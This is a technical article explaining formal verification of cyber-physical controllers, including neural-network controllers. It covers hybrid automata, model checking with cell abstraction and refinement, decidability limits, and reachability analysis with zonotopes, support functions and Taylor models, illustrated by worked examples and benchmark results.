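# Formal Verification of Cyber-Physical Controllers and Its Need for Internal Access

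## Controllers, models and specifications

A cyber-physical system joins software to a physical process, and each affects the other over time. Examples include cars with cruise control, aircraft with collision avoidance, insulin pumps and planetary rovers. The software that directs the physical process is called the *controller*. Unlike testing, which tries only some situations, formal verification attempts to prove mathematically, before deployment, that the system cannot reach a dangerous state in any situation within stated limits.

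Such a proof starts from a description of the system, which raises a worry about controllers that nobody can read. The worry has grown with neural networks, which engineers train on data instead of writing by hand. A controller learned this way is also called a *policy*. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, accept that formal methods can handle small networks by analysing their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. But they argue that networks with millions or billions of weights are generally too large for this and need testing from the outside. How far this is true depends on which part of the system is hidden and what one wants to prove.

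### Plant, controller and closed loop

Engineers call the physical process the *plant*. According to Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan's *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, engineers in industry model the plant with equations of motion and the controller as a program, and add assumptions about the environment. The *closed loop* is the plant and controller running together, with each one's output feeding the other.

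Adaptive cruise control, for example, holds a car at a chosen speed on an empty road and slows it to keep its distance behind a slower vehicle. The plant is the motion of the two cars. A radar measures the distance to the car ahead and that car's speed, and other sensors measure the car's own speed. The controller turns these measurements into an acceleration command, which changes the car's motion and therefore the next radar reading. The driver in front may brake at any time, and the sensors are noisy. Such influences from outside the loop are called *disturbances*.

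The *state* is the list of numbers that, together with future disturbances, determines what happens next. A *trajectory* is the course of the state over time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a cruise-control benchmark from a yearly comparison of verification tools. Its state has six entries, which are the position, speed and acceleration of the controlled car and of the lead car. The controller is a neural network with five layers of 20 neurons. Every tenth of a second it receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the controlled car's speed, the distance between the cars and their relative speed, and it returns a new acceleration command. The lead car starts between 79 and 100 metres ahead and slightly faster, then suddenly slows down. For the next five seconds, the gap must never fall below 10 metres plus the distance the controlled car travels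 in 1.4 seconds, or 52 metres at a speed of 30 metres per second.

The starting positions and speeds are ranges, so even this modest problem has infinitely many trajectories. Simulation cannot check them all, but the verification tool CORA has produced a proof that covers them for this network.

Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan treat the plant and controller as deterministic and put all the uncertainty into the environment, as a range of allowed disturbances with no probabilities attached. A proof therefore holds for every disturbance in the range, including the worst one, but guarantees nothing about disturbances outside it. For example, if the model limits how hard the lead car can brake and a real car brakes harder, the proof does not apply.

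### Hybrid automata

Physical quantities change smoothly while software switches abruptly, and a model of the closed loop needs room for both. The usual form is the *hybrid automaton*. Henzinger (1996), in *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, explains it with a thermostat. There is one continuous variable, the temperature x, and there are two modes:

- Off: the temperature falls according to dx/dt = −0.1x. The heater may come on once x is below 19, and must come on by the time x reaches 18.
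- On: the temperature rises according to dx/dt = 5 − 0.1x. The heater may go off once x is above 21, and must go off by the time x reaches 22.

The system starts in Off at 20 degrees. According to the equation, the room cools to 19 degrees after about 0.51 time units and to 18 after about 1.05. The heater can come on at any moment between those times, so a single starting temperature leads to infinitely many trajectories, all of which stay between 18 and 22 degrees.

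In general, a hybrid automaton has a finite set of modes. Each mode has its own differential equation and an *invariant*, a condition that must hold for as long as the system stays in that mode (x ≥ 18 in Off). Each switch has a *guard*, the condition that enables it (x < 19), and a *reset*, which specifies how the switch changes the continuous variables. The thermostat's switches do not change the temperature. A trajectory alternates between smooth flows inside a mode and instantaneous jumps, and the full state includes the mode as well as the continuous variables, such as "Off, 19.4 degrees".

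The thermostat's guarantee that the temperature cannot drop below 18 depends on the model's assumption that the heater always comes on in time. The model does not include a relay that sticks, so no proof based on it would reveal that problem.

Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan use a fuller version that includes a house, its heat losses and the outdoor temperature as a disturbance. The outdoor temperature stays between −20 and 50 °C and changes by at most 5 °C an hour. The question is whether a room that starts at 27 °C can ever cool to 10 °C. Much of the field consists of questions like this. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan give the general form as whether any trajectory leads from a given set of initial states to a given set of unsafe states within a given time horizon. The *reachable set* contains every state that the closed loop can enter under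 the allowed disturbances, and the system is safe when this set contains no unsafe states.

### Safety, liveness and temporal logic

A *safety property* is a requirement that some bad event never happens, such as a collision. A *liveness property* is a requirement that some good event eventually happens, such as a car reaching its chosen speed. A recording of one collision shows that the car violates the safety property, but no finite recording can show that it violates the liveness property, because the car might still reach its speed after the recording stops. If the car must reach its speed within 100 seconds, a recording of that length can show a violation. Corso and colleagues give a requirement of this kind as an example of a safety property.

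Ordinary language is too loose for a proof, so engineers write requirements in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time. Signal temporal logic is the common choice for cyber-physical systems. Its formulas combine comparisons between measured quantities ("distance below 500") with *and*, *or* and *not*, and with the operators *always*, *eventually* and *until*, each of which can carry a time interval. Corso and colleagues write one requirement for aircraft collision avoidance as follows:

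□[0,∞) ¬(d_h < 500 ∧ d_v < 100)

Here d_h is the horizontal and d_v the vertical distance between two aircraft in feet, ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and □ means "always" over the interval written after it. The formula requires that the aircraft are never both closer than 500 feet horizontally and closer than 100 feet vertically at the same time during that interval. Two aircraft 300 feet apart horizontally satisfy the formula as long as they are at least 100 feet apart vertically. If the ¬ applied to each comparison separately, the formula would forbid two aircraft from flying at the same altitude even if they were a hundred miles apart.

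A requirement that must "always" hold also has no time limit. Sasaki and colleagues use the same 500-by-100-foot zone in a benchmark with a neural collision-avoidance system, but the tools have to show only that the aircraft keep more than 100 feet of vertical separation at each of ten one-second steps. Such a proof covers only ten seconds of flight from the stated starting conditions.

### Verification, validation and falsification

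In its guidance for systems engineers, NASA uses verification to answer "Was the end product realized right?" and validation to answer "Was the right end product realized?" For cruise control, showing that the gap never falls below the 1.4-second rule is verification. Deciding whether 1.4 seconds is enough on a wet road is validation, and no proof about the rule can settle it. NASA's notion of verification includes tests, demonstrations and inspections. *Formal* verification is narrower and means mathematically proving that a model satisfies a specification.

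*Falsification* instead searches for a single run, meaning an initial state and a history of disturbances, that violates the specification. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan point out that a system may be safe even if a verifier finds no proof, and unsafe even if a falsifier finds no violation. An example by Chen and Sankaranarayanan shows how easily a search can miss something. They simulated a small automaton with four modes 5,000 times from random starting points, and one of the modes appeared in only six runs. If the unsafe states had been in that mode, an engineer who stopped after 500 runs would more likely than not have seen nothing wrong.

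A verifier can therefore return three verdicts. *Verified* means that it has found a proof, *falsified* that it has found a concrete violation, and *unknown* that it has found neither. A verifier is *sound* if it returns *verified* only when the model is safe. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that always returns *unknown* is sound but useless.

Useful tools also return "unknown" quite often, because they usually cannot compute the exact reachable set. Instead, they compute an *over-approximation*, a larger set guaranteed to contain it. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does the exact set, and the system is safe. If the larger set does contain unsafe states, the exact set may still contain none, so the tool cannot decide. On a spacecraft-docking benchmark, for example, the simulated runs looked stable, but the set CORA computed grew so fast that the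 result was inconclusive.

The research community treats a wrong verdict as far worse than none. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest for tools that analyse neural networks without a plant. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, "unknown" earned none, and an incorrect answer lost 150. When two tools disagreed, the organisers placed the burden of proof on the tool that reported a violation, which is reasonable because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

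Rounding errors complicate even that check. Earlier editions of the contest accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool's proof and another tool's counterexample could in principle both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers changed the rule so that only a counterexample that meets the specification exactly can overturn a proof. CORA has a similar safeguard for closed loops. When a simulated run appears to violate the specification, the tool recomputes that run with guaranteed bounds before it reports a violation.

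### What the verifier can see

A verifier has *white-box access* to a component if it can read the component's equations, code or weights. It has *black-box access* if it can only choose inputs and observe outputs. Each such trial is a *query*. A verifier with *grey-box access* can make queries and also has some structural knowledge, such as where the mode switches are or how fast the output can change as the input changes.

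These labels apply to components, not whole systems. A car maker may have good equations for its own vehicle but use a supplier's controller whose internals it cannot see. "Black box" is also used more loosely. Corso and colleagues apply it both to a system whose model is unknown and to one whose model is known but too complex to reason about. A supplier could solve the first problem by sharing the model, but that would not help with the second.

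### A running example

A system with a single number as its state is enough to compare what different methods need. The plant is

x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5u(k),

where k counts time steps and u is the controller's command. The controller is u = −x: it pushes the state back towards zero in proportion to its distance from it. The same controller is also a very small neural network. Many networks use a unit called ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero, so that ReLU(z) = max{0, z}. Two such neurons suffice:

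u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x).

The left-hand term is zero for positive x, and the right-hand term is zero for negative x. In both cases the other term gives −x. The initial states are all x from 1 to 2, the unsafe states are all x ≤ −0.5, and there is no disturbance.

Research problems have the same ingredients but more dimensions. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022) covers a discrete-time linear plant controlled by a ReLU network, with an initial set and an unsafe set. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) adds plant and measurement noise with known bounds but unknown probabilities.

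When the plant and controller are both known, the proof is short. Substituting the controller into the plant gives x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.5x(k) = 0.5x(k), so the state halves at every step. From [1, 2] it moves to [0.5, 1], then to [0.25, 0.5], and so on towards zero. The state stays positive and so never reaches −0.5, which makes the closed loop safe over an unlimited horizon.

This argument used the plant's equation, the initial interval and the controller's exact formula, but a safety proof doesn't need the exact formula. The next state is unsafe only if x + 0.5u ≤ −0.5, or equivalently u ≤ −1 − 2x. At x = 1 the controller would have to command −3 or lower, and it commands −1. At x = 2 the threshold is −5, and it commands −2. Someone who could guarantee u > −1 − 2x at every state the loop enters could prove the system safe without knowing that u = −x. This is hard to guarantee because the interval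 from 1 to 2 alone contains infinitely many states.

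## How model checking searches every state of a model

Model checking proves a safety property by exploring a model until it finds no new states. A computer can only do this directly if the model has finitely many states. For continuous systems, a verifier therefore groups the states into finitely many cells and searches the cells.

### Transition systems and the search

A *transition system* consists of a set of states, some of which are initial, and a set of transitions from one state to another. Krishna and Trivedi (2015), in *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, write Post(s) for the set of states reachable from a state s in one transition. Post(s) may contain several states, for example because a disturbance can push the system in different directions, and a proof has to cover all of them.

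To check a safety property, a model checker builds up a set R of the states it has found:

1. Put all initial states into R.
2. If R contains an unsafe state, stop and report the path that led there.
3. Add all successors of the states in R.
4. If this added nothing new, stop and report that the model is safe. Otherwise return to step 2.

If the model has finitely many states, the search must end, because every round except the last adds at least one state to R, the set of states reached so far. If the search ends without finding an unsafe state, R is a *fixed point*, meaning that every step from a state in R leads to a state in R. No trajectory can leave R, so the model never reaches an unsafe state, however long it runs.

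Liveness properties need a different search, because no finite recording can show a violation. But in a finite model, a run that goes on forever must repeat a state, so a violation can be a path that ends in a loop. In the general procedure Krishna and Trivedi describe, the tool builds a second automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate the requirement, runs it alongside the model, and looks for a loop that both allow.

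### State explosion

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, as Luckeneder (2022) explains in *Approaches to Cyber-physical (model) Model-checking*. Ten on/off variables have 1,024 combinations, and a hundred have about 10^30. Because of this growth, called *state explosion*, a program that stores states one by one quickly runs out of memory.

*Symbolic* model checking stores sets of states as formulas rather than storing each state separately. The formula "the door is open" covers half of all combinations of the on/off variables, however many other variables there are, and the tool computes the successors of the whole set at once. *Bounded* model checking asks a solver whether any path of at most k steps reaches an unsafe state. This often finds errors quickly, but if the solver finds none, a longer path may still reach an unsafe state.

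The aerospace company Rockwell Collins used the symbolic model checker NuSMV on the software that decides which information appears on which cockpit display. Engineers had drawn the software as a block diagram in Simulink, a widely used modelling language. Rockwell Collins' *Lessons from Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* (2012) reports that the model had 16,117 blocks and more than 10^37 reachable states. At a billion states per second, a program would need about 3 × 10^20 years to visit them all. The engineers checked 573 properties and corrected 98 errors in early versions of the design, and the company reported no errors in the field.

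That model suited the method well because its variables were on/off values and choices from short lists. It also had no plant. To prove something about a car or an aircraft, a model checker needs a model of the physical environment as well, and physical quantities are continuous.

### Dividing a continuous system into cells

In the running example, the state starts between 1 and 2, halves at every step and must stay above −0.5. A verifier can divide the interval from 0 to 2 into four cells. It draws an arrow from one cell to another if at least one state in the first cell moves to the second in one step.

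| Cell | Where its states are one step later | Arrows to |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.5) | [0, 0.25) | [0, 0.5) |
| [0.5, 1) | [0.25, 0.5) | [0, 0.5) |
| [1, 1.5) | [0.5, 0.75) | [0.5, 1) |
| [1.5, 2] | [0.75, 1] | [0.5, 1) and [1, 1.5) |

The last cell has two arrows because of a single state, x = 2, which moves to exactly 1.

The search starts with the two cells that contain initial states, [1, 1.5) and [1.5, 2]. The first round adds [0.5, 1), the second adds [0, 0.5), and the third adds nothing, so the four cells are a fixed point. None of them contains an unsafe state, and every step of the real system follows one of the arrows, so the closed loop is safe for all time.

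Without cells, the search would never have finished, because each round would add states closer to zero. Grouping states into cells loses some precision, since 0.1 and 0.4 fall in the same cell, but it lets the search end after three rounds.

Every arrow in the table came from the controller's formula, and a query could not have replaced that formula. If a verifier queries a hidden controller at x = 1.2 and receives the command −1.2, the next state is 0.6, so there is an arrow from [1, 1.5) to [0.5, 1). The same cell could still have other arrows, because the controller might command −10 at x = 1.3. The proof depends on which arrows are missing, and one query can only show that an arrow exists. Black-box checking, which learns an automaton from queries, must also deal with this problem.

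As in the earlier proof, the verifier does not need the exact formula. Suppose it has only the range of commands in each cell: between −0.5 and 0 for states in [0, 0.5), between −1 and −0.5 for states in [0.5, 1), and so on. It must then allow for any command in the range at any state in the cell. From [1, 1.5), for example, the next state could be anywhere between 0.25 and 1, instead of between 0.5 and 0.75. From [0, 0.5) it could be as low as −0.25, which requires a fifth cell, (−0.5, 0), where the commands lie between 0 and 0.5. States in that cell move to somewhere between −0.5 and 0.25, without reaching −0.5. The five cells are again a fixed point with no unsafe states. Guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the command in each cell are therefore enough for this proof, whatever kind of program computes the command.

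For a plant with differential equations, the arrows are hard to compute. The verifier must construct a flowpipe, a set that encloses all trajectories leaving a cell. Fehnker, Clarke and colleagues point out in *Refining Abstractions of Hybrid Systems Using Counterexample Fragments* that each arrow therefore takes much more computation than in a purely discrete system. Dividing the continuous variables into cells also causes state explosion. The cruise-control benchmark has six continuous variables, and dividing each into 100 parts would produce 10^12 cells. Chen and Sankaranarayanan note that this tiling often limits how many variables such methods can handle.

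### Spurious counterexamples and refinement

Larger cells make the search smaller but can produce false alarms. Suppose the verifier uses only two cells, [0, 1) and [1, 2], and the requirement is that the state is below 1 after two steps. The states in [1, 2] move to [0.5, 1], so this cell has an arrow to [0, 1). It also has an arrow back to itself, because 2 moves to 1. The search follows this second arrow twice and finds a path that is still in [1, 2] after two steps, which seems to violate the requirement.

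No real trajectory does this, since it would have to start at 4 or higher. The path is a *spurious* counterexample. Each step is possible alone, but the first ends at 1 and the second would have to start at 2. The verifier treats these two states as one because they share a cell. If it splits the cell at 1.5, the arrows from [1, 1.5) and [1.5, 2] match those in the table, except for the merged lower cell. The longest path that stays at or above 1 is now [1.5, 2] followed by [1, 1.5), and the next step leads below 1, so the requirement holds.

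Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues automated this procedure for finite models in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*. The tool first checks a coarse model that over-approximates the original, so a proof for the coarse model also covers the original. If the tool finds a counterexample, it tries to reproduce it in the original model. If it succeeds, the error is real. Otherwise, the tool finds where the path becomes impossible, splits the cell responsible and checks again.

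The smallest example is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. Merging green and yellow into a single state "go" creates a path on which the light stays on "go" forever, although the real light always returns to red. Finding the way to split merged states that adds the fewest new states is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, so the tool uses a good split that may not be the smallest. The method also worked on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches, each of which stores one bit. Two existing versions of the model checker had failed to verify the design. The new tool simplified 144 of its roughly 350 variables, made three refinements and found a subtle error.

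For the requirements the method covers, the loop always ends on a finite model, because the model allows only finitely many splits. *Abstraction and counterexample-guided refinement in model checking of hybrid systems*, by Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues, extended the method to systems with continuous state spaces. These can be split forever, so the loop may keep refining without reaching a verdict.

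### Which hybrid automata are decidable

A problem is *decidable* if some program always stops with the correct answer. Whether a finite transition system can reach an unsafe state is decidable, because the search above is such a program. For hybrid automata, decidability depends on the equations and switches they contain.

*Timed automata* are the best-known decidable class. Their only continuous variables are clocks, which all run at the same constant speed. A switch can require a condition on a clock, such as "more than 3 seconds since the last radar reading", and can reset clocks to zero. Clocks take infinitely many values, but if the conditions compare them only with whole numbers, the automaton's possible behavior depends only on each clock's whole-number part, whether its fractional part is zero, and which clock will reach its next whole number first. Once a clock passes the largest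 number in any condition, its exact value no longer matters.

This leaves a finite number of groups. All states in a group can make the same switches in the same order, so a search over the groups produces no spurious counterexamples. Krishna and Trivedi call such a grouping a finite *bisimulation* and show that any hybrid automaton with one can be checked like a finite model. They list UPPAAL among the mature tools for timed automata.

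*What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) extends the decidable cases to some *rectangular* automata, in which each variable may change at any rate within a fixed range. In the paper's example, the water level in a tank falls by 2 to 4 centimetres per second or rises by 1 to 3, depending on a valve. The problem is decidable if the automaton never compares two variables with different ranges and is *initialized*, meaning that a variable gets a new value whenever its range of rates changes. The proof translates an automaton with n variables into a timed automaton with 2n + 1 clocks.

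Real plants rarely meet the second condition. The water level does not jump when someone turns the valve, and the room in the thermostat example keeps its temperature when the heater comes on. Dropping the condition can make the problem undecidable. Henzinger and colleagues proved that adding a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause and resume, to a timed automaton has this effect.

Whether model checking can always give an answer also depends on the number of variables. In *On the Analysis of Dynamical Systems having Piecewise-Constant Derivatives*, Asarin, Maler and Pnueli studied systems that divide space into regions and move in a straight line at constant speed within each. A program can always decide whether such a system gets from one given set of states to another if it has two variables, but no program can do this for every system with three or more.

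This is because even such simple motion can carry out computations. According to *On some relations between dynamical systems and transition systems* (1994), three dimensions are enough to imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Krishna and Trivedi give a version for hybrid automata with five variables, four that run at speed 1 and one at speed 2. They store a counter c as the number 1/2^c, so halving the number adds one to the counter. With two such counters, the automaton can imitate any program, and it reaches a mode called HALT exactly when the program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, so no algorithm can decide for every such automaton whether it reaches HALT.

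### What undecidability rules out in practice

These results show that no verifier can stop with the correct verdict on every automaton in the class, but a proof may still be possible for a particular one. An engineer usually has only one automaton to verify, as in the running example, which took three rounds.

*A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) describes reachability as *semi-decidable* for linear hybrid automata, whose conditions and rates are all given by linear constraints. This means a search will eventually find a path to an unsafe state if there is one, but may run forever if the system is safe. The search without cells in the running example behaved this way. Most practical tools instead use over-approximation, which does not guarantee a verdict.

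Undecidability is also a separate problem from hidden internals. The theorems already assume that the verifier has the complete automaton, with every equation and switch, so publishing a controller's code would not make the problem decidable. They apply to both hand-written and learned controllers.

In industrial use, a model checker may be unable to search a model fully, or even to translate it. *Evaluating Model Testing and Model Checking for Finding Requirements Violations* (Nejati, Gaaloul and colleagues, 2019) reports results for the commercial model checker QVTrace on 11 Simulink models from an aerospace and defence company, which had planted typical faults in them. Of the models' 92 requirements, QVTrace proved 41, in 0.63 seconds on average, and found violations of 23. For another 17, it could check only a limited number of steps, or none at all. The remaining 11 belonged to an autopilot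 model that it could not translate.

The researchers also ran a testing tool that repeatedly simulated the models and searched for violations. It found 40, including all 23 that QVTrace had found, but it could not prove that any requirement held. In a model of two connected water tanks, it found violations of eight requirements that had passed the bounded check. That check had covered fewer than 270 steps, but the violations appeared at around step 500 or 1,000.

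One of the 11 models was a small neural network with two hidden layers. QVTrace could not check either of the network's two requirements for a single step, and stopped after 14 minutes on one and 33 minutes on the other. QVTrace relied on a general-purpose solver, and specialised tools have since done much better, as CORA's proof for the cruise-control network shows.

QVTrace could not analyse the original autopilot model because it combined six continuous controllers with a physical model of the aircraft and the wind. Removing the wind model and replacing some continuous operations with discrete steps made the analysis possible, but such changes can alter the model's behaviour, and requirements that involve wind can no longer be checked. Nejati and colleagues add that industrial models often contain third-party code that is hard to translate, and that engineers may have to replace black-box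 components with concrete implementations before a model checker can start. A proof about the replacement applies to the supplier's code only if the replacement allows every behaviour of that code.

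## How reachability analysis encloses every trajectory

Reachability analysis starts with the set of initial states and moves the whole set forward in time, without first dividing the state space into cells. The result is a *flowpipe*, a chain of sets in which each set contains every state the system can enter during one short interval. If no set in the chain contains an unsafe state, the model is safe until the end of the last interval.

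### One step for a linear plant

The running example has a continuous-time version. The plant is dx/dt = u + w, where the disturbance w can take any value between −0.1 and 0.1 and can change at any moment. With the controller u = −x, the closed loop is

dx/dt = −x + w.

The initial states are again all x from 1 to 2, and the unsafe states are all x ≤ −0.5.

This system is *linear*, which means that the rate of change is a weighted sum of the state variables and inputs. With several variables, the weights form a matrix A, and here A is just −1. After a time δ, a linear system has multiplied its initial state by e^(Aδ) and added an effect of the disturbance that does not depend on where it started. A tool can therefore move all the initial states at once. For δ = 0.1, it proceeds as follows:

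1. Multiply the initial set by e^(−0.1), or about 0.905. This turns [1, 2] into [0.905, 1.810].
2. Find the largest possible effect of the disturbance. If w stays at 0.1 or −0.1 for the whole step, it shifts the state by about 0.0095, so the possible shifts form the set V = [−0.0095, 0.0095].
3. Add every element of V to every element of the set from step 1. This operation is the *Minkowski sum*, written ⊕, and it gives [0.895, 1.819].

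The result contains exactly the states the system can be in at t = 0.1. A proof must also cover the times in between, because a car that is safe at 0 and 0.1 seconds could still hit something at 0.05. Every trajectory in this example decreases throughout the step, so the smallest interval that covers the whole step is [0.895, 2], from the lowest final state to the highest initial state.

With more variables, trajectories can curve, and joining the first and last sets with straight lines may not be enough. Suppose that a state moves around a circle of radius 1. The straight line between two points on the circle runs inside it, so the line misses the arc along which the state actually travels. Tools therefore *bloat* the set, which means enlarging it by a guaranteed bound on how far trajectories can bend. Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous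 Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation*, use the formula

Ω(0) = CH(X₀, e^(Aδ)X₀ ⊕ E ⊕ Ψ).

X₀ is the initial set, E bounds the bending, Ψ over-approximates the effect of the disturbance, and CH is the *convex hull*, the smallest set without dents that contains both arguments. For the example, the formula gives about [0.884, 2], slightly wider than the exact [0.895, 2]. A step one tenth as long would make E about a hundred times smaller.

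The tool needs this formula only for the first interval. Every state the system can enter during the second interval lies one step after a state from the first, so each further set follows from the one before:

Ω(i+1) = e^(Aδ)Ω(i) ⊕ V.

From the exact Ω(0) = [0.895, 2], the tool computes the next set, Ω(1) = [0.801, 1.819], which covers the times from 0.1 to 0.2. It repeats this step until it reaches the time horizon.

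A flowpipe normally covers only a bounded period, but sometimes the tool can extend the result to all later times. In the example, Ω(42) is about [−0.085, 0.128], which lies inside the slightly larger interval [−0.11, 0.13]. One step takes this larger interval to about [−0.109, 0.127], which also lies inside [−0.11, 0.13]. The larger interval is therefore a fixed point, as in model checking, and the system is safe for all time.

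CORA used a similar check in the 2026 edition of the yearly ARCH competition, which also supplied the cruise-control benchmark. The task was to show that three vehicles in a platoon always keep their distance when communication can fail at uncertain times. Althoff, Carraro and colleagues (2026) report in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report: Continuous and Hybrid Systems with Linear Continuous Dynamics* that CORA enlarged the reachable set at 50 seconds by 1% and checked that the system later re-entered this enlarged set.

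### Switching between modes

For a hybrid automaton, the tool must also determine when a switch can happen. It intersects each set in the flowpipe with the guard, applies the reset to the overlap, and uses the result as an initial set in the new mode. It also intersects the sets with the mode's invariant to remove states the system cannot enter in that mode.

In the thermostat example, the room starts at 20 degrees and the heater can come on anywhere between 19 and 18 degrees. With steps of 0.1 time units, six sets in the flowpipe overlap this range, the first covering times 0.5 to 0.6 and the last 1.0 to 1.1. Each overlap starts a new flowpipe with the heater on. Several sets in each new flowpipe then overlap the guard for switching the heater off, so the number of flowpipes multiplies with every switch.

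Tools prevent this by merging overlapping intervals. In this example, the result would be a single interval from 18 to 19 degrees, which no longer records which temperature belongs to which time. A tool that cannot merge may never finish. Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report: Continuous and Hybrid Systems with Nonlinear Dynamics*, describe a spacecraft that approaches a space station and may abort the approach at any moment within a 30-minute window. The tool Ariadne could not complete this benchmark because it had no way to recombine the resulting sets.

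### How to store a set

In one dimension every set in the flowpipe is an interval, but with more variables the tool must choose a kind of shape for the sets. The choice determines which operations it can compute exactly and which it must over-approximate.

| Shape | Multiply by a matrix | Minkowski sum | Convex hull of two sets | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | approximate | exact | approximate | exact with another box |
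| Zonotope | exact | exact | approximate | approximate |
| Polytope | exact | exact but expensive | exact | exact |
| Support function | exact | exact | exact | approximate |

A *box* gives each variable its own interval. Boxes take little computation, but they cannot rotate. If the plant turns a square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around the result has twice the area. After eight such turns, the real square is back where it started, but the computed box has 256 times its area.

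A *zonotope* avoids this problem. It consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, g_p called generators, and it contains every point c + α₁g₁ + … + α_p g_p in which each α lies between −1 and 1. To multiply a zonotope by a matrix, the tool multiplies the centre and each generator by that matrix. To form the Minkowski sum of two zonotopes, it adds their centres and joins their lists of generators. In the example, the interval [1, 2] has centre 1.5 and generator 0.5. After one step, the zonotope has centre 1.357 and generators 0.452 and 0.0095.

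The list of generators grows at every step, so tools regularly replace a zonotope with a slightly larger one that has fewer generators. The property being verified limits how many they can drop. In a version of the platoon benchmark where communication could fail at any time, Althoff and colleagues tightened a distance limit from 50 to 42 metres. CORA then needed twice as many generators and steps less than half as long, and its computation time rose from 8 to 25 seconds.

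A *polytope* is a set with flat faces, such as a cube or a pyramid. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) lists all four operations among those that turn polytopes into polytopes. However, the recurrence needs a Minkowski sum at every step, and *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019) points out that this sum takes a lot of computation for polytopes. The recurrence takes little computation with zonotopes, but intersecting a zonotope with a guard usually produces a shape that is not a zonotope.

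A *support function* describes a convex set by how far it extends in each direction. For a direction ℓ, its value is the largest ℓ·x over all points x in the set. The value for the Minkowski sum of two sets is the sum of their values, so the tool only has to add numbers. *Ellipsotopes* (2021) notes that tools can only over-approximate intersections when using support functions.

Support functions are useful because a safety proof may need very few directions. If the unsafe states are those where one temperature exceeds a limit, the tool only has to compute how far each set extends towards higher values of that temperature.

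Bjørn and colleagues combine support functions with zonotopes and choose the length of each step according to the property being checked. Their algorithm starts with a large step and halves it only when the resulting set overlaps the unsafe states. On a heat-flow model with 200 variables, it needed 28 steps, while a fixed-step method needed 20,000. On a model with 578 variables, it finished in 2.6 seconds, compared with 123 and 688 seconds for two established algorithms. The coarse flowpipe applies only to the property it was computed for, so checking a new property requires a new computation.

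### Nonlinear plants

Most vehicles, chemical reactions and bodies have nonlinear dynamics. Their equations contain products, powers or trigonometric functions of the state, so no single matrix maps every state to its later state. Chen and Sankaranarayanan's survey describes two main ways to handle nonlinear systems.

*Conservative linearization* replaces the equations with linear ones in a small region and treats the error as an additional disturbance. Suppose that dx/dt = −x² and that x stays between 1 and 2 during the next step. Around the midpoint 1.5,

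−x² = 2.25 − 3x − (x − 1.5)².

The last term lies between −0.25 and 0 throughout the region, so every trajectory of the original system there is also a trajectory of dx/dt = −3x + 2.25 + e, where e can vary within that range. The tool can therefore use the linear method. When the flowpipe is about to leave the region, the tool linearizes again in a new one.

Smaller regions give smaller errors. If the tool splits the region at 1.5 and linearizes around the midpoint of each half, the error range shrinks from 0.25 to 0.0625. But splitting each of n variables in two turns one set into 2^n sets, which brings back state explosion.

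A *Taylor model* keeps some of the curvature instead. It consists of a polynomial p and an interval I such that the true function always lies within p + I over a given domain. For dx/dt = −x² with an initial state x₀ between 1 and 2, the state up to time 0.1 satisfies

x(t) ∈ x₀ − x₀²t + [0, 0.067].

Adding the next term, x₀³t², reduces the remainder to [−0.014, 0].

This equation's solution has a simple formula, so the remainder is easy to check. Most plants have no such formula, so the tool has to guess a remainder. It then integrates the plant's equation along all the functions within p + I. If the results all lie within p + I, the true solution does too. Otherwise, the tool enlarges the remainder or shortens the step.

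Taylor models also track how quantities that depend on the same initial state are related. In the discrete running example, x lies between 1 and 2, and the command u = −x lies between −2 and −1. A tool that stores only these two ranges computes the next state x + 0.5u as [1, 2] + [−1, −0.5] = [0, 1.5], although the true range is [0.5, 1]. One step later it gets [−0.75, 1.5], which contains unsafe states, so it can no longer prove that the system is safe. A Taylor model writes x as 1.5 + 0.5r and u as −1.5 − 0.5r, with r between −1 and 1. The next state is then 0.75 + 0.25r, which gives exactly [0.5, 1].

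### How errors accumulate

Each step can add over-approximation, which later steps carry forward. In the linear example this does little harm, because every step shrinks existing errors by about 10%. If the equation were dx/dt = x, each step would enlarge them by about 10%, and an error of 0.001 would grow to 22 within 10 time units.

Nonlinear plants add a feedback effect, because a larger set must be linearized over a larger region, which increases the error and makes the next set larger still. Shorter steps do not always help, because more steps also give errors more opportunities to accumulate, as Bjørn and colleagues note.

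The results for a model of enzyme activity with seven variables show how much depends on the tool. Geretti and colleagues started each variable within a small distance of a fixed value and measured how wide the computed range of one variable was after 20 time units:

| Tool | Width when starting within ±0.01 | Within ±0.05 | Within ±0.1 | Time for ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariadne | 0.004 | 0.029 | 0.21 | 299 s |
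| CORA | 0.004 | 0.042 | 0.060 | 248 s |
| DynIbex | 0.01 | 0.40 | 2.07 | 1,820 s |
| JuliaReach | 0.003 | 0.019 | 0.031 | 0.9 s |

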